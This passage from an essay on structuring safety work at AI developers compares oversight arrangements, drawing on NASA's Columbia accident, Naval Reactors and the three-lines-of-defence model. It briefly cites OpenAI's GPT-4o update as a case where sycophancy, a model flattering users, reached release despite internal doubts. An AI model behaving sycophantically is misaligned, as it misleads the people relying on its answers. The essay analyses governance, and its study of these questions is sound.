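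One of its models was Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for nuclear propulsion in the US Navy. There the technical staff who set the requirements are responsible for safety, and somebody else manages the programme's costs and schedule. Key headquarters staff regularly rotate into field jobs to stay familiar with operations. Leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if there are none, management has to do the critical examination itself. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, though it's impossible to tell how much of that record came from the structure and how much from training, money and strict discipline.

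The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies rockets before US Air Force launches. The Board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for those launches and 14.6% for commercial ones, and credits independent verification with much of the difference. I am cautious about this comparison because the two groups of launches may have used different rockets and had very different budgets.

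NASA did create some independent engineering capacity afterwards. According to BTW Media, a review group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it had to address before flying again. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA paused flights again and redesigned that part. Greater independence hadn't prevented a failure that NASA's engineers didn't fully understand.

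Some differences also make NASA's solution harder for AI developers to copy. NASA's engineers could fire foam at a wing panel and measure the hole, but AI developers have no agreed standard for a safe model, so an authority with sole power to grant exceptions would have fewer firm rules to enforce. AI developers are also racing each other to release models, a pressure NASA didn't face with the shuttle.

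### The three lines of defence

Many companies, especially banks, divide these jobs using a standard model called the three lines of defence, which became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests how an AI developer could use it.

| Line | What it does | Who does it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Does the research, builds the products and manages their risks | Research leads and product managers, under an executive such as the chief scientist or chief technology officer |
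| Second | Helps the first line manage risk, and monitors and challenges how it does so | A risk management team under a chief risk officer, with legal and compliance staff |
| Third | Checks the work of the other two lines and reports to the board of directors | Internal audit, a unit independent of management; an independent ethics board could help |

For a jailbreak classifier, the team that builds it and chooses its threshold is in the first line. A risk team in the second line asks why the threshold isn't stricter and whether the tests resemble real attacks. Internal auditors later check whether the risk team asks such questions, perhaps by hiring a red team, and report their findings to the board. The board needs the auditors because its outside members work part-time and would otherwise depend on what executives choose to report.

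Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid putting their AI safety researchers in the second line, because technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility. If those researchers also build safeguards, they would be challenging their own work. In these terms, an executive who runs both research and safety, as Mia Glaese does at OpenAI, belongs to the first line, so someone outside her teams would need to check her work even if it were excellent.

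Keeping safety researchers out of the second line could leave it without the expertise to challenge anyone, because they may be the only people who understand the models well enough. Critics found the same lack of expertise at banks, along with three other weaknesses: the first line often had incentives to put profit ahead of caution, second-line staff worked too closely with the risk-takers and picked up their attitudes, and internal audit was only as good as the individual auditors.

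Another weakness is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, without realising this. The extra layers also take time and money, and they can create a false sense of security if each group assumes that another has dealt with the problem. Supporters argue that writing down who covers which risk instead exposes the gaps. Either could happen, and defining three lines doesn't automatically settle who may stop an evaluation.

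There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Most of the evidence he found is about internal audit alone. In one survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, but this doesn't show that the risk fell. Banks that used the model have also had scandals, though they may have applied it badly.

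The better argument for this structure at AI companies is that most have so little of it that even a mediocre version could help. Stelling and colleagues found a wider gap between typical and best practice in governance than in any other part of companies' safety policies. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best commitment on each point would score 75%. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. Companies can borrow this kind of arrangement from older industries now, but they may have to wait for better ways to measure AI risk.

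Schuett sees outside auditors as an addition to internal ones, because outsiders may lack context and usually see a company at only one point in time. Embedded evaluators would partly overcome both limits if they get the access that companies have promised.

### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Gains | Costs | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint team | Researchers learn early what real traffic demands, and each safeguard has an owner | Launches and maintenance crowd out long projects | Nobody is working on anything that will outlast the next release |
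| Separate teams with rotating staff | People carry methods one way and knowledge of real failures the other | Projects lose people halfway, and newcomers need training | Only junior staff rotate, or methods still stall when one team hands them to the other |
| Protected research group | Work can last for years and ask unwelcome questions | The group may lose touch with products, and is easy to cut | Other teams keep borrowing its people or chips, or nobody ever asks for its results |
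| Independent approver | Somebody without a launch target can say no | Releases take longer, and the approver needs its own experts | It hears about problems last, or executives overrule it without giving reasons |

A company can combine an independent approver with any of the other three options, because the approver concerns who decides and the others concern who does the work. The GPT-4o update and the Columbia accident both suggest separating approval first. In each case some people had doubts, but those who could act on them were under pressure to carry on. The same cases suggest keeping the technical work close together, because OpenAI's sycophancy research never reached the release tests and NASA's safety engineers had little effect on the shuttle's design.

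There is less evidence for rotation, although it sounds like an attractive compromise. Naval Reactors rotates headquarters staff into the field, which isn't quite the same as moving a researcher into a product team for a year. Researchers might reasonably fear that a year of fixing false alarms would leave them with no papers and hurt their careers. A company that wants people to rotate would have to promote them for it.

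The budget is probably the hardest of the three decisions. Safeguards for the next model can share a budget with that model, since its release depends on them. Research that won't help for three years needs money and chips that a product manager can't take back. Given what happened with OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team, it seems safer to promise a share of each year's computing power than a fixed amount, and to publish how much the research group received.

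A small developer doesn't have enough staff for all of this. If it has six people working on safety, splitting them into three departments would leave nobody enough time to do anything properly. One joint team and an outside approver might suit it better, if the approver can delay a release and doesn't depend on the developer for most of its income.

It will often be hard to tell whether an approver is any good. If an approver has never delayed a release, the builders may be very careful, or the approver may be approving everything. A company could find out by occasionally submitting a safeguard with a known flaw, without warning the approver, and checking whether the approver rejects it.
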